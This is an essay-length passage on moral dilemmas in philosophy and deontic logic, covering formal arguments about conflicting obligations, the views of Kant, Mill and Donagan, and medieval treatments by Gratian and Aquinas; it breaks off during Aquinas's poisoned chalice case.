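# When an agent's obligations cannot all be met

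## What a conflict of obligations is

An agent has a conflict of obligations when it ought to do each of several things and can do any one of them, but cannot do them all. For example, a doctor who has promised to attend a wedding faces such a conflict if she comes across an injured cyclist on the way. Moral philosophers usually call these situations moral dilemmas. Lawyers also deal with them, as do logicians who work on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

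For most of the history of ethics, philosophers assumed that a sound moral theory always leaves the agent at least one option that is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* attributes this assumption to Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, whose theories otherwise differ greatly. Philosophers began to challenge it seriously in the 1960s. Some now hold that a blameless agent can face a situation in which every option is wrong. Others think this can happen only to people who have already done something wrong. Still others think most conflicts disappear once the agent ranks the obligations by importance.

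The best-known early case is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates asks Cephalus whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Suppose a man borrows weapons from a friend of sound mind, and the friend goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates says that the borrower ought not to return them and would not be acting justly if he did, and Cephalus agrees. A little later, Cephalus's heir, Polemarchus, agrees with Socrates that what the friend deposited is still "due to him in a sense". The weapons still belong to the friend, so the borrower has an obligation to give them back, but he also has an obligation to protect people from harm, which plainly matters more. He can also return the weapons later, when the friend has recovered.

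The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives a case in which neither obligation clearly outweighs the other. Someone promises one friend, Jones, to meet him now, and promises another friend, Smith, not to meet Jones now. Keeping either promise means breaking the other. People do make promises like these, under pressure or when distracted.

### Defeated obligations and genuine dilemmas

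Ross supplied the terms that most writers use for the difference between these cases. A prima facie obligation holds unless a weightier one defeats it. An all-things-considered obligation is what the agent ought to do once every relevant obligation is considered. The man with the borrowed weapons has two prima facie obligations, and his all-things-considered obligation is to keep the weapons for now. His obligation to return them is a defeated obligation, which means that it applies to him but gives way to the weightier one. McConnell's model of this relation, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), is the case of someone who misses lunch with a friend to help an accident victim.

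A genuine dilemma is a conflict in which no obligation is defeated, so the agent does wrong whatever they do. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a leading defender of dilemmas, makes it a condition that neither requirement overrides the other. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, instead describes dilemmas by their outcome, as situations in which every available act is morally wrong in a sense that makes blame or guilt appropriate. He adds that the less "wrong" is taken to imply, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist.

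One description can apply without the other. If two obligations balance exactly, neither defeats the other, yet one can still hold that the agent's all-things-considered obligation is only to fulfil one or the other. On that view, an agent who fulfils either has done nothing wrong. A philosopher can therefore accept that obligations sometimes tie while denying that there are dilemmas, so whether the "so that" in the definition holds is part of the dispute.

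It is also easy to mistake ignorance for a dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France whose brother had been killed by the Germans. The student wanted to join the fight against them, but he was also his mother's one consolation. Many readers cannot say what he ought to do, partly because the facts are uncertain. If he knew that he would make a real difference to the war, the obligation to fight might prevail, and if he knew that he would make none, the obligation to his mother might. One obligation may be stronger even if the agent does not know which. McConnell compares this to a historian or physicist who has some evidence for each of two incompatible hypotheses and does not conclude that neither is correct. Both sides in the debate accept that agents are often ignorant in this way. This limits what hard cases can prove. As Nair (2015) notes in *Moral dilemmas*, the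 cases that seem to reveal dilemmas may only involve agents who do not know what they ought to do.

A further distinction is between situations in which several incompatible acts are obligatory and those in which every possible act is forbidden. Sartre's student, if he faces a dilemma at all, is in the first kind of situation. The usual example of the second is the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her children will die. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic may rule out the first kind but still allow the second. Whether they can depends on how one defines "forbidden". Suppose there are only two options, and "forbidden" means "obligatory not to do". Then refraining from one option is the same as taking the other, so forbidding both amounts to requiring both, and the distinction disappears.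 Anyone who wants to keep the distinction has to reject some step in this argument.

Conflicts also differ in how they arise. A circumstantial conflict arises through no fault of the agent, while a self-caused one results from the agent's earlier wrongdoing, and the standard example of the latter goes back in its essentials to Thomas Aquinas. The promises to Jones and Smith can belong to either class. If the person knew when promising Smith that this contradicted the promise to Jones, the conflict is self-caused. If someone promises to visit two friends on different days, and an airline then moves one friend's flight so that only one day is left for both visits, the conflict is circumstantial. McConnell reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent, so an argument that there are no genuine dilemmas in his sense leaves open whether agents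 can face dilemmas through their own wrongdoing.

### Why a conflict is not yet a contradiction

The two obligations in a genuine dilemma do not formally contradict each other, although many people feel that it must be logically impossible for the same act to be both required and forbidden. Write OA for "the agent ought to do A" and ¬ for "not". If A is meeting Jones, the promises to Jones and Smith give OA (she ought to meet Jones) and O¬A (she ought not to meet Jones). The contradictory of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that she ought to meet Jones", which nobody has asserted. Similarly, it makes sense to say that someone wants to go to a party and also wants not to go.

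Robaldo and Pozzato's *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), a paper on software that checks data against legal rules, illustrates the same point with a building. People ought to leave if there is a fire inside and stay if there is a sandstorm outside. When both happen at once, whoever is in the building will violate one of the two obligations. Violations are ordinary events, whereas the statement that one animal is both a dog and a cat could not be true. Robaldo and Pozzato therefore reject logics that treat the two obligations as an absurdity, and want a legal reasoning system to record the conflict and notify legislators.

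In logic, a set of sentences is consistent if they could all be true together. In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus applied this notion to the rules behind obligations. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, quotes her definition, on which rules are consistent as long as people in at least one possible world could obey every one of them, whatever circumstances arose there. "Open the gate at noon" and "keep the gate shut all day" are inconsistent because nobody could obey both in any possible world. "Keep your promises" and "help the injured" are consistent because there could be a world in which keeping a promise never prevents anyone from helping the injured.

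Under Marcus's definition, a moral code that produces dilemmas can be logically consistent, but this does little to help a person in a dilemma. McConnell gives the example of a criminal defence lawyer who must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. These duties are consistent because there is a possible world in which no client lies under oath, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just done so. McConnell suggests that opponents of dilemmas worry less about inconsistency than about lack of guidance, since an agent can't work out what to do from a theory that recommends incompatible acts.

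### The argument from deontic consistency

A genuine dilemma does become a contradiction if we add certain principles about obligation, each of which looks harmless. There are two well-known ways to derive the contradiction, and both start from the same description of the dilemma. Suppose a woman has promised to meet Jones at the station at noon and to visit Smith in hospital at noon, but the two places are an hour apart. Let A be meeting Jones and B be visiting Smith. ◇ means that something is possible for her, □ means that it is physically necessary, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

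One of the arguments uses these two principles:

- Deontic consistency: OA → ¬O¬A. If an act is obligatory, it is not also obligatory to refrain from it.
- Inheritance: □(A → B) → (OA → OB). If doing A necessarily brings B with it, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too.

The derivation, in a slightly shortened form of the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes as follows.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Source of the line |
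|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | She ought to meet Jones. | the dilemma |
| 2 | OB | She ought to visit Smith. | the dilemma |
| 3 | ¬◇(A ∧ B) | She cannot do both. | the dilemma |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | Visiting Smith necessarily means not meeting Jones. | line 3 |
| 5 | OB → O¬A | If she ought to visit Smith, she ought not to meet Jones. | line 4 and inheritance |
| 6 | O¬A | She ought not to meet Jones. | lines 2 and 5 |
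| 7 | ¬O¬A | It is not the case that she ought not to meet Jones. | line 1 and deontic consistency |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Inheritance turns two separate appointments into a requirement and a prohibition on the same act, and deontic consistency rules out that combination.

Deontic consistency is hard to give up because it follows from two principles that many regard as true by definition: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and whatever is permissible is not forbidden. Even E. J. Lemmon, an early defender of dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

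Examples give inheritance more mixed support. In its favour, Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* uses the case of a speed limit. If drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles per hour, we conclude without hesitation that they ought to drive at less than a hundred. Other instances are odd. Posting a letter entails posting it or burning it, so by inheritance "John ought to post the letter" implies "John ought to post the letter or burn it". Some logicians argue that this conclusion is true but misleading to say to someone who knows that John ought to post the letter. Others take such cases as a reason to reject inheritance.

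### The argument from ought implies can

The more famous argument starts from the same three lines and adds a different pair of principles:

- Ought implies can: OA → ◇A. An agent is obliged to do only what the agent is able to do.
- Agglomeration: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B). Whoever ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both A and B.

McConnell sets it out in seven lines, which can be given in six.

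| Line | In symbols | In words | Source of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | She ought to meet Jones. | the dilemma |
| 2 | OB | She ought to visit Smith. | the dilemma |
| 3 | ¬◇(A ∧ B) | She cannot do both. | the dilemma |
| 4 | O(A ∧ B) | She ought to do both. | lines 1 and 2 and agglomeration |
| 5 | O(A ∧ B) → ◇(A ∧ B) | If she ought to do both, she can do both. | ought implies can |
| 6 | ¬O(A ∧ B) | It is not the case that she ought to do both. | lines 3 and 5 |

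Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Each appointment alone satisfies "ought implies can", since she can get to either the station or the hospital. The contradiction arises only when agglomeration joins the two obligations into one that she cannot fulfil.

Agglomeration, the principle that someone who has several duties ought to carry them all out, sounds natural. McConnell compares it to necessity. If A must be the case and B must be the case, then A and B together must be the case, and logicians have long treated obligation as a kind of necessity. But many expressions do not combine in this way. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, a post, gives the example of "can afford", since Alice may be able to afford either of two cars but not both. The analogy with necessity cannot settle whether "ought" behaves more like "must" or more like "can afford", because a sceptic doubts that obligation is like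 necessity in the first place.

Both arguments concern a single agent, but obligations can also conflict between people. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Antigone ought to bury her brother and Creon, the ruler, ought to prevent the burial, so one of them must fail to meet an obligation. McConnell argues that such conflicts do not contradict the principles, because no single agent can choose both that Antigone buries her brother and that Creon prevents it. Nobody therefore has a combined obligation to which "ought implies can" would apply.

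### What happens when a principle goes

One might think of accepting dilemmas and simply dropping deontic consistency, so that "she ought to" and "she ought not to" can stand side by side. That is not enough. Nair shows why with a short chain of reasoning, which begins from a pair of directly opposed obligations:

1. She ought to meet Jones. (OA)
2. She ought not to meet Jones. (O¬A)
3. She ought to meet Jones or set fire to the town hall. This follows from line 1 by inheritance, since meeting Jones entails meeting him or doing anything else one cares to name.
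4. She ought to set fire to the town hall. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

The last step has the same form as a good inference, even though it looks outrageous. If a citizen's country requires him to fight or perform public service, and his religion requires him not to fight, he rightly concludes that he ought to perform public service. Logicians call it deontic explosion when one conflict makes every act obligatory, so that the agent can no longer tell duties from anything else.

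The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic groups the logics that avoid explosion by what they give up. Some drop agglomeration, some drop or weaken inheritance, and others change the logic of negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. All of them block some good inferences as well as explosion. Suppose the woman with the opposed promises about Jones also has two obligations unrelated to him: she ought to visit Tom, and if she visits him, she ought to give him a letter. In any of these logics, it no longer follows that she ought to give Tom the letter.

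Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, makes a similar complaint about Bernard Williams, the British philosopher whose 1965 essay made agglomeration a central issue. Williams rejected every application of the principle, which Beirlaen considers too crude. Adaptive logics suspend a principle only for obligations that actually conflict, which would allow the woman to conclude that she ought to deliver Tom's letter. Nair doubts that any logic in the strict sense can keep both the speed-limit inference and the citizen's inference without explosion. He instead proposes a theory of reasoning in which learning something new can oblige a person to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

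### Which premise each position gives up

Philosophers who deny that obligations ever really conflict can keep all four principles by rejecting the description in lines 1 to 3, at least when "ought" means what the agent ought to do all things considered. McConnell writes their thesis as (OA ∧ OB) → ◇(A ∧ B), meaning that if the woman really ought to do each, she can do both. Since she cannot do both, either at most one of the obligations holds or she is obliged only to do one or the other. These philosophers could also give up "ought implies can" or agglomeration for unrelated reasons and still rely on the argument from deontic consistency.

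Ranking the obligations also challenges line 1 or line 2 of the derivation. If one obligation outranks the other, the lower one holds only prima facie, so the line that states it fails as an all-things-considered claim and neither contradiction follows. Ranking rules doesn't help when a single rule generates both obligations, as the rule about promises does here, because a rule can't outrank itself. The woman would need some other reason to prefer Jones or Smith, or permission to choose between them.

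Alan Donagan is the modern defender of the view that only an agent's own fault can make wrongdoing unavoidable. He denies that lines 1 to 3 are ever true together of an innocent agent, so he can keep all four principles for innocent agents. But he allows that a wrongdoer may face a real dilemma, and neither derivation depends on how the woman came to make her promises. If she made them knowing that they clashed, and both still bind her, the contradictions follow just as before. McConnell says that if self-caused conflicts were the only dilemmas, nobody would be tempted to call moral reasoning incoherent. That may be true, but it does not identify which line to reject.

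Those who believe that blameless agents can face genuine dilemmas accept lines 1 to 3 and must give up at least one principle in each argument. Lemmon and Roger Trigg answered the argument from ought implies can by giving up that principle, while Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration. The argument from deontic consistency uses neither principle, so it needs a different response. The common one is to deny inheritance, and anyone who keeps inheritance must give up deontic consistency. John Holbo has proposed keeping the principles as truths about ideal worlds only. In the actual world, they would only encourage an agent to look for a permissible option, which may not exist.

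According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the debate has concerned "ought implies can" and agglomeration, although deontic consistency and inheritance are more plausibly true by virtue of their meaning. Whichever principle defenders of dilemmas reject, they need a reason other than the dilemmas themselves. Otherwise they rely on cases that their opponents reject because of that same principle, and neither side gives the other a reason to change its mind. Of these principles, "ought implies can" and inheritance are the ones philosophers have most often questioned on independent grounds.

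## The view that obligations never really conflict

Anyone who denies that obligations conflict has to explain the cases in which they seem to. Kant thought these cases involve two reasons for acting, only one of which is strong enough to create a duty. Mill thought they involve two working rules that are both subordinate to a higher principle. Donagan thought one of the two rules has a condition that the case doesn't meet.

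### Kant: only grounds of obligation conflict

Kant argues in a few lines of his *Metaphysics of Morals* that duties cannot conflict. *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), an essay from an online debate about Kant's politics at Cato Unbound, quotes the passage at length. Kant holds that a duty is an objectively necessary act and that two opposed rules cannot both be necessary. If it is a duty to act on one of them, acting on the other is contrary to duty, so "a collision of duties and obligations is inconceivable". An agent can, however, have two "grounds of obligation", one of which is too weak to create an obligation. The stronger ground then prevails, but Kant does not count this as one obligation taking precedence over another.

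Kant's argument depends on the idea that duty is a kind of necessity, which people who believe in dilemmas can reject. He also explains only what happens when one ground of obligation is stronger than the other, and the passage contains no rule for grounds of equal strength.

Commentators disagree about how much moral weight an overridden ground of obligation has. The Cato Unbound essay illustrates Kant's point with a teenage guitarist who has resolved to take every chance to play in public. A bar manager asks whether he is over 21, and he can play only if he lies. His resolution was a rule he had made for himself, so he breaks no duty when it gives way to the duty not to lie. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, agrees that Kant leaves no room for genuine dilemmas but takes the overridden grounds more seriously, as the results of valid arguments that the agent correctly judges to apply.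 This makes them look much more like Ross's prima facie obligations, and it is easier to see why someone might regret setting one aside.

Kant's division of duties also keeps them from conflicting. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to lie, prohibit certain acts without exception. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, apply only to acts that perfect duties permit. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. The householder may refuse to answer or stall. If that fails, on the Cato Unbound essay's reading, he must let the victim die, since the duty to help never extended to lying. The two duties do not conflict, but many readers find the result appalling, and a theory without conflicts can still give the wrong answer.

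### Mill: one principle to decide between the others

Mill thought that morality could have only one ultimate principle. In a passage that Sayre-McCord quotes, he argued that if there were several, the same act might be right by one and wrong by another, and people would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". He proposed the principle of utility, which assesses acts by how much happiness they produce. People usually rely on secondary principles, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and turn to the principle of utility when these clash.

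A moral theory with a single principle can still produce dilemmas. Sayre-McCord imagines a theory that consists entirely of the rule "always keep your promises". Anyone whose promises turned out to be incompatible would break this rule whatever they did. Mill's principle avoids the problem because it compares the options. In the standard modern version, which McConnell uses, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. If an agent's three options would produce 10, 10 and 2 units of happiness, either of the first two is right. As long as the number of options is finite, at least one is at least as good as every other, so the agent always has a permissible option.

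This guarantee applies to each agent separately. McConnell describes two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday. Only one doll is left in town, and neither parent knows about the other. As far as each can foresee, buying it is the best thing to do. Utilitarianism therefore requires each of them to buy the doll, although they cannot both succeed.

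### Donagan: absolute rules with conditions built in

Donagan, who allowed dilemmas only for wrongdoers, held that moral rules are absolute, so no rule ever overrides another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, he answered the objection that two absolute rules would eventually clash by arguing that each rule contains tacit conditions, which account for apparent exceptions.

A rule of Donagan's type might require people to return what they have borrowed if the owner asks for it and is of sound mind. Under this rule, a man who borrowed weapons from a friend who has since gone mad has no obligation to return them until the friend recovers, so no obligation is defeated when he keeps them.

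It is difficult to say where the conditions come from. If a philosopher adds a new one every time two rules clash, the rules will never conflict, but this is not evidence that obligations never really conflict. A condition needs some support apart from the conflict it removes. The condition about borrowed weapons has it, because a sane lender would hardly want them returned to him while he was mad. A similar understanding is harder to find behind the rule against killing.

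### Why a moral theory should guide action

Kant, Mill and Donagan might each be right about many cases without showing that every agent has a permissible option. The main argument for that general claim starts from the premise that people want a moral theory largely because they want to know what to do. In McConnell's version, a theory guides action properly if it classifies each of the agent's options as forbidden, merely permissible or obligatory. If several options are right, the agent is obligated to do one of them but may choose which.

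A theory can fail to do this by recommending incompatible acts, as when it implies that the woman should be at both the station and the hospital at noon. It can also fail by recommending nothing, because it provides no way, even in principle, to determine what she should do. The philosopher Thomas Hill calls these failures "gaps". In ordinary ignorance, by contrast, the theory has an answer that the agent hasn't worked out.

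A theory that is silent about the woman's case leaves her knowing no more about where to go at noon than she did before, though she still has to go somewhere. Silence may seem a lesser fault than requiring the impossible, but if it did not count as a failure, a theory could avoid every dilemma by making no recommendation in difficult cases.

The argument explains why people would want a theory without dilemmas or gaps, but it less clearly shows that such a theory is true. A theory may be accurate even if it disappoints people who want guidance. Sayre-McCord opposes dilemmas but allows that their defenders can treat a clash between basic principles as a discovery about moral life. A theory that produces dilemmas can also give some guidance, since requiring the woman to go to both places at least rules out staying at home. McConnell concludes that each side proposes its own test of a good moral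 theory. Opponents of dilemmas want guidance, while defenders want a theory that fits common sense and ordinary experience. He regards the choice between these tests as itself a moral question.

Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, draws a weaker conclusion from the same facts about deliberation. Deliberating about what to do makes sense only if it can end in a verdict that the agent can act on, so people who deliberate proceed as if every conflict had a solution. Cholbi compares this to the assumption, which he takes from Kant, that scientific knowledge forms a unified whole. Scientists whose theories do not fit together keep looking for a better one, although they do not know that it exists. Similarly, people must assume when they deliberate that there are no dilemmas, but they cannot know that this is true. This seems about as much as the argument from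 guidance can support. The argument gives an agent a reason to keep looking for a permissible option, even though there may not be one.

### Two equal claims from the same rule

Examining a case more closely does not help if the competing claims are alike in every relevant respect. Donagan discussed a case in which identical twins are in danger and a rescuer can save only one. The same rule requires her to save each twin, and no further fact about them would make one claim stronger than the other.

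It seems that she ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second, and so will do wrong whatever she does. An opponent of dilemmas has to deny that she has two separate obligations. Donagan does this by examining what the rule demands. A duty to help people extends only to the help one can give, which here is one rescue. She must save one twin or the other, and saving either fulfils the duty completely, so although the other twin's death is a terrible loss, she has not wronged him.

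Many everyday judgments fit this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can afford a meaningful donation to only one of several worthy charities. Few people would say that this donor fails morally whatever he does. But the charities have no particular claim on him, and Sayre-McCord points out that choosing among equally needy people who have no such claim is not a dilemma. The example therefore doesn't settle cases where each person is owed something.

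Donagan's fireman is a better test. Rescuing people is his job, so the residents of a burning building can expect more from him than from a passer-by. Suppose there are five residents and he can reach only three. If he owed each of them a rescue, he would fail two people however well he worked. On Donagan's approach, his duty is to save those he can, and he has fulfilled it once the three are out. This limit does have independent support, because no fire service could sensibly undertake to save everyone in every fire.

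Promises are harder to treat in this way. The woman promised Jones that she would meet him, not that she would meet him unless she went to see Smith instead. If a tacit condition released people from a promise whenever they had made another one, promises would be worth very little. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) argues instead that both promises create prima facie obligations, and that the conflict between them may be insoluble, but that the woman's only all-things-considered obligation is to satisfy one or the other. Michael Zimmerman, another opponent of dilemmas, similarly says that the mother in *Sophie's Choice* ought to save one of her children, since that is the best she can do.

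This is known as the disjunctive answer (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B"). It blocks both derivations of a contradiction by rejecting their first two lines. The logician John Horty has worked out a formal version of it. Some ways of choosing may still be wrong because, as Sayre-McCord notes, other obligations may still apply. A rescuer who saved one twin because a relative had bribed her would have done something wrong, even though she had saved one of the two.

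The philosopher Earl Conee's answer is that each act is permitted and neither is required, which is compatible with the disjunctive answer. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, sets out the test that Conee uses. An act is obligatory only if the agent performs it in all of the morally best lives that she could lead from then on. The rescuer saves the first twin in some of those lives and the second in others, so neither rescue is obligatory. But she saves one twin or the other in all of them. The disjunctive answer makes this an obligation, which explains why she may not walk away. Saying only that either rescue is permitted and neither is required leaves this obligation out, since the same could be said of seeing two equally good films, and nobody does wrong by seeing neither.

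Philippa Foot, a British moral philosopher, thought that in some conflicts both obligations remain, but there is no truth about which one the agent ought to fulfil all things considered. This view also avoids the contradiction, but leaves what Hill would call a gap. It has some appeal in the case of Sartre's student, whose duties to his mother and his country are so different that calling them equal seems as arbitrary as ranking them. It fits the case of the twins less well, because we do know that the rescuer ought to save one of them.

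### When every option is forbidden

The disjunctive answer is most natural when an agent has two good things to do and time for only one. It is less plausible when every option is forbidden, because it then requires the agent to choose among wrongs. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, calls these situations prohibition dilemmas and argues they are much harder to rule out on conceptual grounds than conflicts between requirements.

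Vallentyne's reason is that "obligatory" is ambiguous. In a strong sense, an act is obligatory if it is permissible and none of its alternatives is. Two incompatible acts cannot both meet this condition, so there are no dilemmas of strong obligation. In a weak sense, an act is obligatory if none of its alternatives is permissible, whether or not the act itself is. If everything is forbidden, every act is obligatory in the weak sense, and knowing that an act is obligatory no longer helps anyone choose. Vallentyne gives the example of a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. A member who makes two incompatible promises may have no permissible option under the rules. The rules are harsh but coherent, so the meaning of "permissible" does not guarantee that there is always a permissible act.

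Sophie can save her son, save her daughter or refuse to choose, in which case the guard will have both children killed. Suppose all three are forbidden, the first two because they involve handing a child over to be killed and the third because it allows both to die. The disjunctive answer would then oblige her to do one of the three, which is useless, since she will fulfil that obligation whatever she does. To get the instruction "save one or the other", we have to remove refusal from the list, and the obvious reason for removing it is that two deaths are worse than one. The disjunctive answer therefore works here only if we compare the options.

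Vallentyne finds the same assumption in Conee's argument. Conee says that two incompatible acts cannot both occur in all of the best lives open to an agent, which is true because there is always at least one best life. Conee allows that morality may demand only a life that is good enough. If "good enough" means good in comparison with the alternatives, some life will always qualify and the argument still works. But it might mean a life in which the agent breaks no promises. Then the club member with two incompatible promises has no life that is good enough, and Conee's argument no longer rules out a dilemma. People who believe in dilemmas usually hold non-comparative standards of this kind, so Vallentyne thinks the argument will not persuade them.

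The dispute then depends on which absolute prohibitions there are. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* proposes that one could settle it by asking whether morality can absolutely prohibit allowing certain things, as well as doing them. If it prohibits only doing them, an agent can often comply by refusing to act, as Kant's householder does when he refuses to lie, and as Sophie could by refusing to choose. But if allowing both children to die is also absolutely prohibited, Sophie would violate a prohibition by refusing as well.

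Opponents of dilemmas can reply that a non-comparative standard treats Sophie unfairly. Sayre-McCord develops this reply into an argument for revising any theory that produces dilemmas. The revision adds one exception: whenever the theory would require two acts that the agent cannot both perform, it requires only one or the other. The revised theory keeps the original's principles and values, including any claim that some values cannot be measured against each other, but no longer condemns people for failing to do the impossible. Most believers in dilemmas agree that such condemnation is unfair, and often say that this unfairness is what makes the situations tragic. The revised theory is therefore better by their own standards.

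An obvious objection is that a better morality need not be the one we have, just as the possibility of a fairer tax code does not reduce the tax anyone owes. Sayre-McCord accepts this about law but thinks that morality is different, because finding out what the principles of morality are partly involves finding out which principles deserve our allegiance. If a set of principles is unfair, that is some evidence that they are not the true ones. He does not claim that this evidence must be decisive, and it will not persuade someone who sees nothing unfair in demanding the impossible.

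## The view that only an agent's own fault can make wrongdoing unavoidable

It seems less unfair to condemn people for failing to do the impossible if they are to blame for their situation. Some philosophers therefore accept that an agent can be left without an innocent option, but only through the agent's own earlier fault. The view began in a medieval dispute about church law, and its modern supporters still use the Latin terms of the theologian Thomas Aquinas.

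### The lesser of two evils

According to M. V. Dougherty's book *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* (2011), Gratian finished the *Decretum*, a collection of church law, between 1139 and 1158. In its opening part, *The Treatise on Laws*, Gratian says that natural law allows no exemptions "except perhaps when one is compelled to choose between two evils". He quotes a church council at Toledo, which advised people in this position to choose the evil that makes them less guilty. The council judged it better to break a promise to commit a crime than to keep it. Breaking the promise offends God and stains the promiser, but keeping it shows contempt for God's commands, harms a neighbour and does the promiser still more damage.

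Gratian also quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who compares the agent to a fugitive surrounded by walls who jumps where the wall is lowest. Gregory gives three examples. A man swears to keep a friend's secrets, then learns that the friend is committing adultery and plotting to kill the husband. Another man submits to a spiritual director, who orders him to neglect the things of God. A third buys a church office and repents, but fears that he will do wrong whether he keeps the office or abandons his flock. All three are partly to blame. The first swore for the sake of worldly friendship, the second chose his director carelessly, and the third paid a bribe. Gregory doesn't say that such conflicts arise only through the agent's own fault, but his examples fit that view.

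The principle of the lesser evil applies only when someone must choose between wrongs of their own. In Genesis, Lot offers his daughters to the men of Sodom to protect his guests. Gratian cites Augustine's judgment that nobody should imitate Lot, because we may not do wrong to stop others from doing something worse.

The lawyers who wrote the standard commentary on Gratian, known as glossators, thought he was mistaken to make any exception. They argued that if necessity could force people to do evil, God would be punishing them for something they had not done voluntarily. They also argued that a law must be possible to obey, which is an early form of "ought implies can". They concluded that anyone who seems caught between two evils must have overlooked an innocent option. The man who swore to kill does no wrong by breaking his oath, because the oath is not binding. Someone who knows where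 a fugitive is hiding can stay silent instead of betraying him or lying to his enemy. The glossators do not blame that person even if the enemy draws the right conclusion from the silence.

If there is always an innocent option, nobody needs the principle of the lesser evil. William Mann, in *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of Dougherty's book, adds that the principle can encourage people to think that choosing evil is sometimes permissible. But the glossators did not end the debate. Holopainen, in *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, another review of the book, describes two thirteenth-century works of theology, one by William of Auxerre and one associated with Alexander of Hales. Both conclude that agents sometimes cannot avoid wrongdoing and advise them to choose the lesser evil.

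### Aquinas on the mistaken conscience

On the usual reading, Aquinas agreed with the glossators about innocent agents, but he had more to say about guilty ones. In *Whether the will is evil when it is at variance with erring reason*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that it is always wrong to act against one's conscience, even when it is mistaken, because one is then choosing what one believes to be evil. But following a mistaken conscience can also be wrong, because an act is bad if it is bad either in itself or in the agent's eyes. If a man's conscience tells him that he ought to sleep with another man's wife, it seems that he will do wrong whether he follows it or not.

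Aquinas replies that it depends on why the man is mistaken. If he has mistaken the woman for his own wife, without any negligence, his ignorance excuses him and he may follow his conscience. If he is ignorant of God's law, which he ought to know, he has no excuse and will do wrong whether or not he follows his conscience. Aquinas thinks he can still avoid doing wrong by giving up the mistaken belief, because "his ignorance is vincible" (he is able to overcome it) "and voluntary". Aquinas compares him to someone who seeks empty glory, who does wrong if he does his duty for the sake of glory and also if he neglects it, but who can give up the bad intention.

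Aquinas put the point slightly differently in *Question Seventeen* of his earlier work *On Truth*, where he says that a man with a mistaken conscience is "not completely perplexed", but is perplexed for "as long as the false conscience remains". Medieval writers called people perplexed when they seemed bound to sin whatever they did. Someone perplexed *simpliciter*, or without qualification, would be in this position without having done anything wrong, while someone perplexed *secundum quid*, or in a certain respect, is in it only given some fault. In *Whether wicked men sin in administering the sacraments*, Aquinas applies the same distinction to priests. A priest in a state of sin who has a duty to give the sacraments can repent and then give them lawfully. If the priest wishes to remain in sin, Aquinas sees "nothing unreasonable in his being perplexed".

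One of a guilty agent's options can still be worse than another. *Question Seventeen* discusses a member of a religious order whose conscience wrongly forbids something harmless that his superior has commanded. As long as the mistake lasts, he sins whether he obeys or refuses, but he sins more by obeying, because he then acts against his conscience. Aquinas therefore compares wrongs, but the man can avoid sinning by changing his conscience.

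The theologian Edmund Santurri argued that the people in these examples are not in dilemmas, because each has an innocent third option. In *Jefte w tarapatach* (2017), the Polish translation of a 1991 essay, Mann replies that the third option is the act that removes the fault, and that the dilemma remains until the agent takes it. This dispute is partly about words, but it matters if the agent has no time to take the third option.

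Some faults also cannot be laid aside. Mann discusses Aquinas's example of a man who has unjustly ruined someone's reputation by revealing a truth, and who could restore it only by lying. Aquinas forbids the lie and tells him to compensate the victim another way. Repentance will not make the public forget what it has heard. Mann concludes that the man still owes something he cannot innocently provide, and that compensation is only a substitute. One could reply that once the lie is ruled out, compensation is all he owes. On Mann's reading, wrongdoing can become unavoidable because of a past act as well as a belief or intention that the agent still has.

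### The persecutors and the poisoned chalice

The glossators discuss the people who put Christ to death because they believed he was a blasphemer. Killing him was wrong, but sparing him would have meant acting against their consciences. The glossators say these people were at fault for negligence, because they should have consulted the Apostles or the Scriptures. Aquinas says something similar about those who killed the Apostles thinking they were serving God.

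On Aquinas's account, the persecutors could escape by giving up their belief, which is harder than giving up an intention. People who are certain that they are right see no reason to inquire, and nobody can drop a belief at will. Mann makes this point about a man with racial prejudices, who cannot directly stop himself from forming biased opinions but can take steps to correct them over time. If the persecutors had only an hour to decide, they may not have had time to correct their mistake. Their situation would still be their own fault, as the view requires, but they would no longer have a way out.

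In the case of the poisoned chalice, the agent is not at fault. Aquinas describes it in *Whether the defects occurring during the celebration of this sacrament can be sufficiently met*. A priest at mass has consecrated the wine and is obliged to drink it, but discovers that someone has poisoned it to kill him. If he drinks it, he kills himself or tests whether God will save him by a miracle. If he refuses, he seems to break the rule of the Church.

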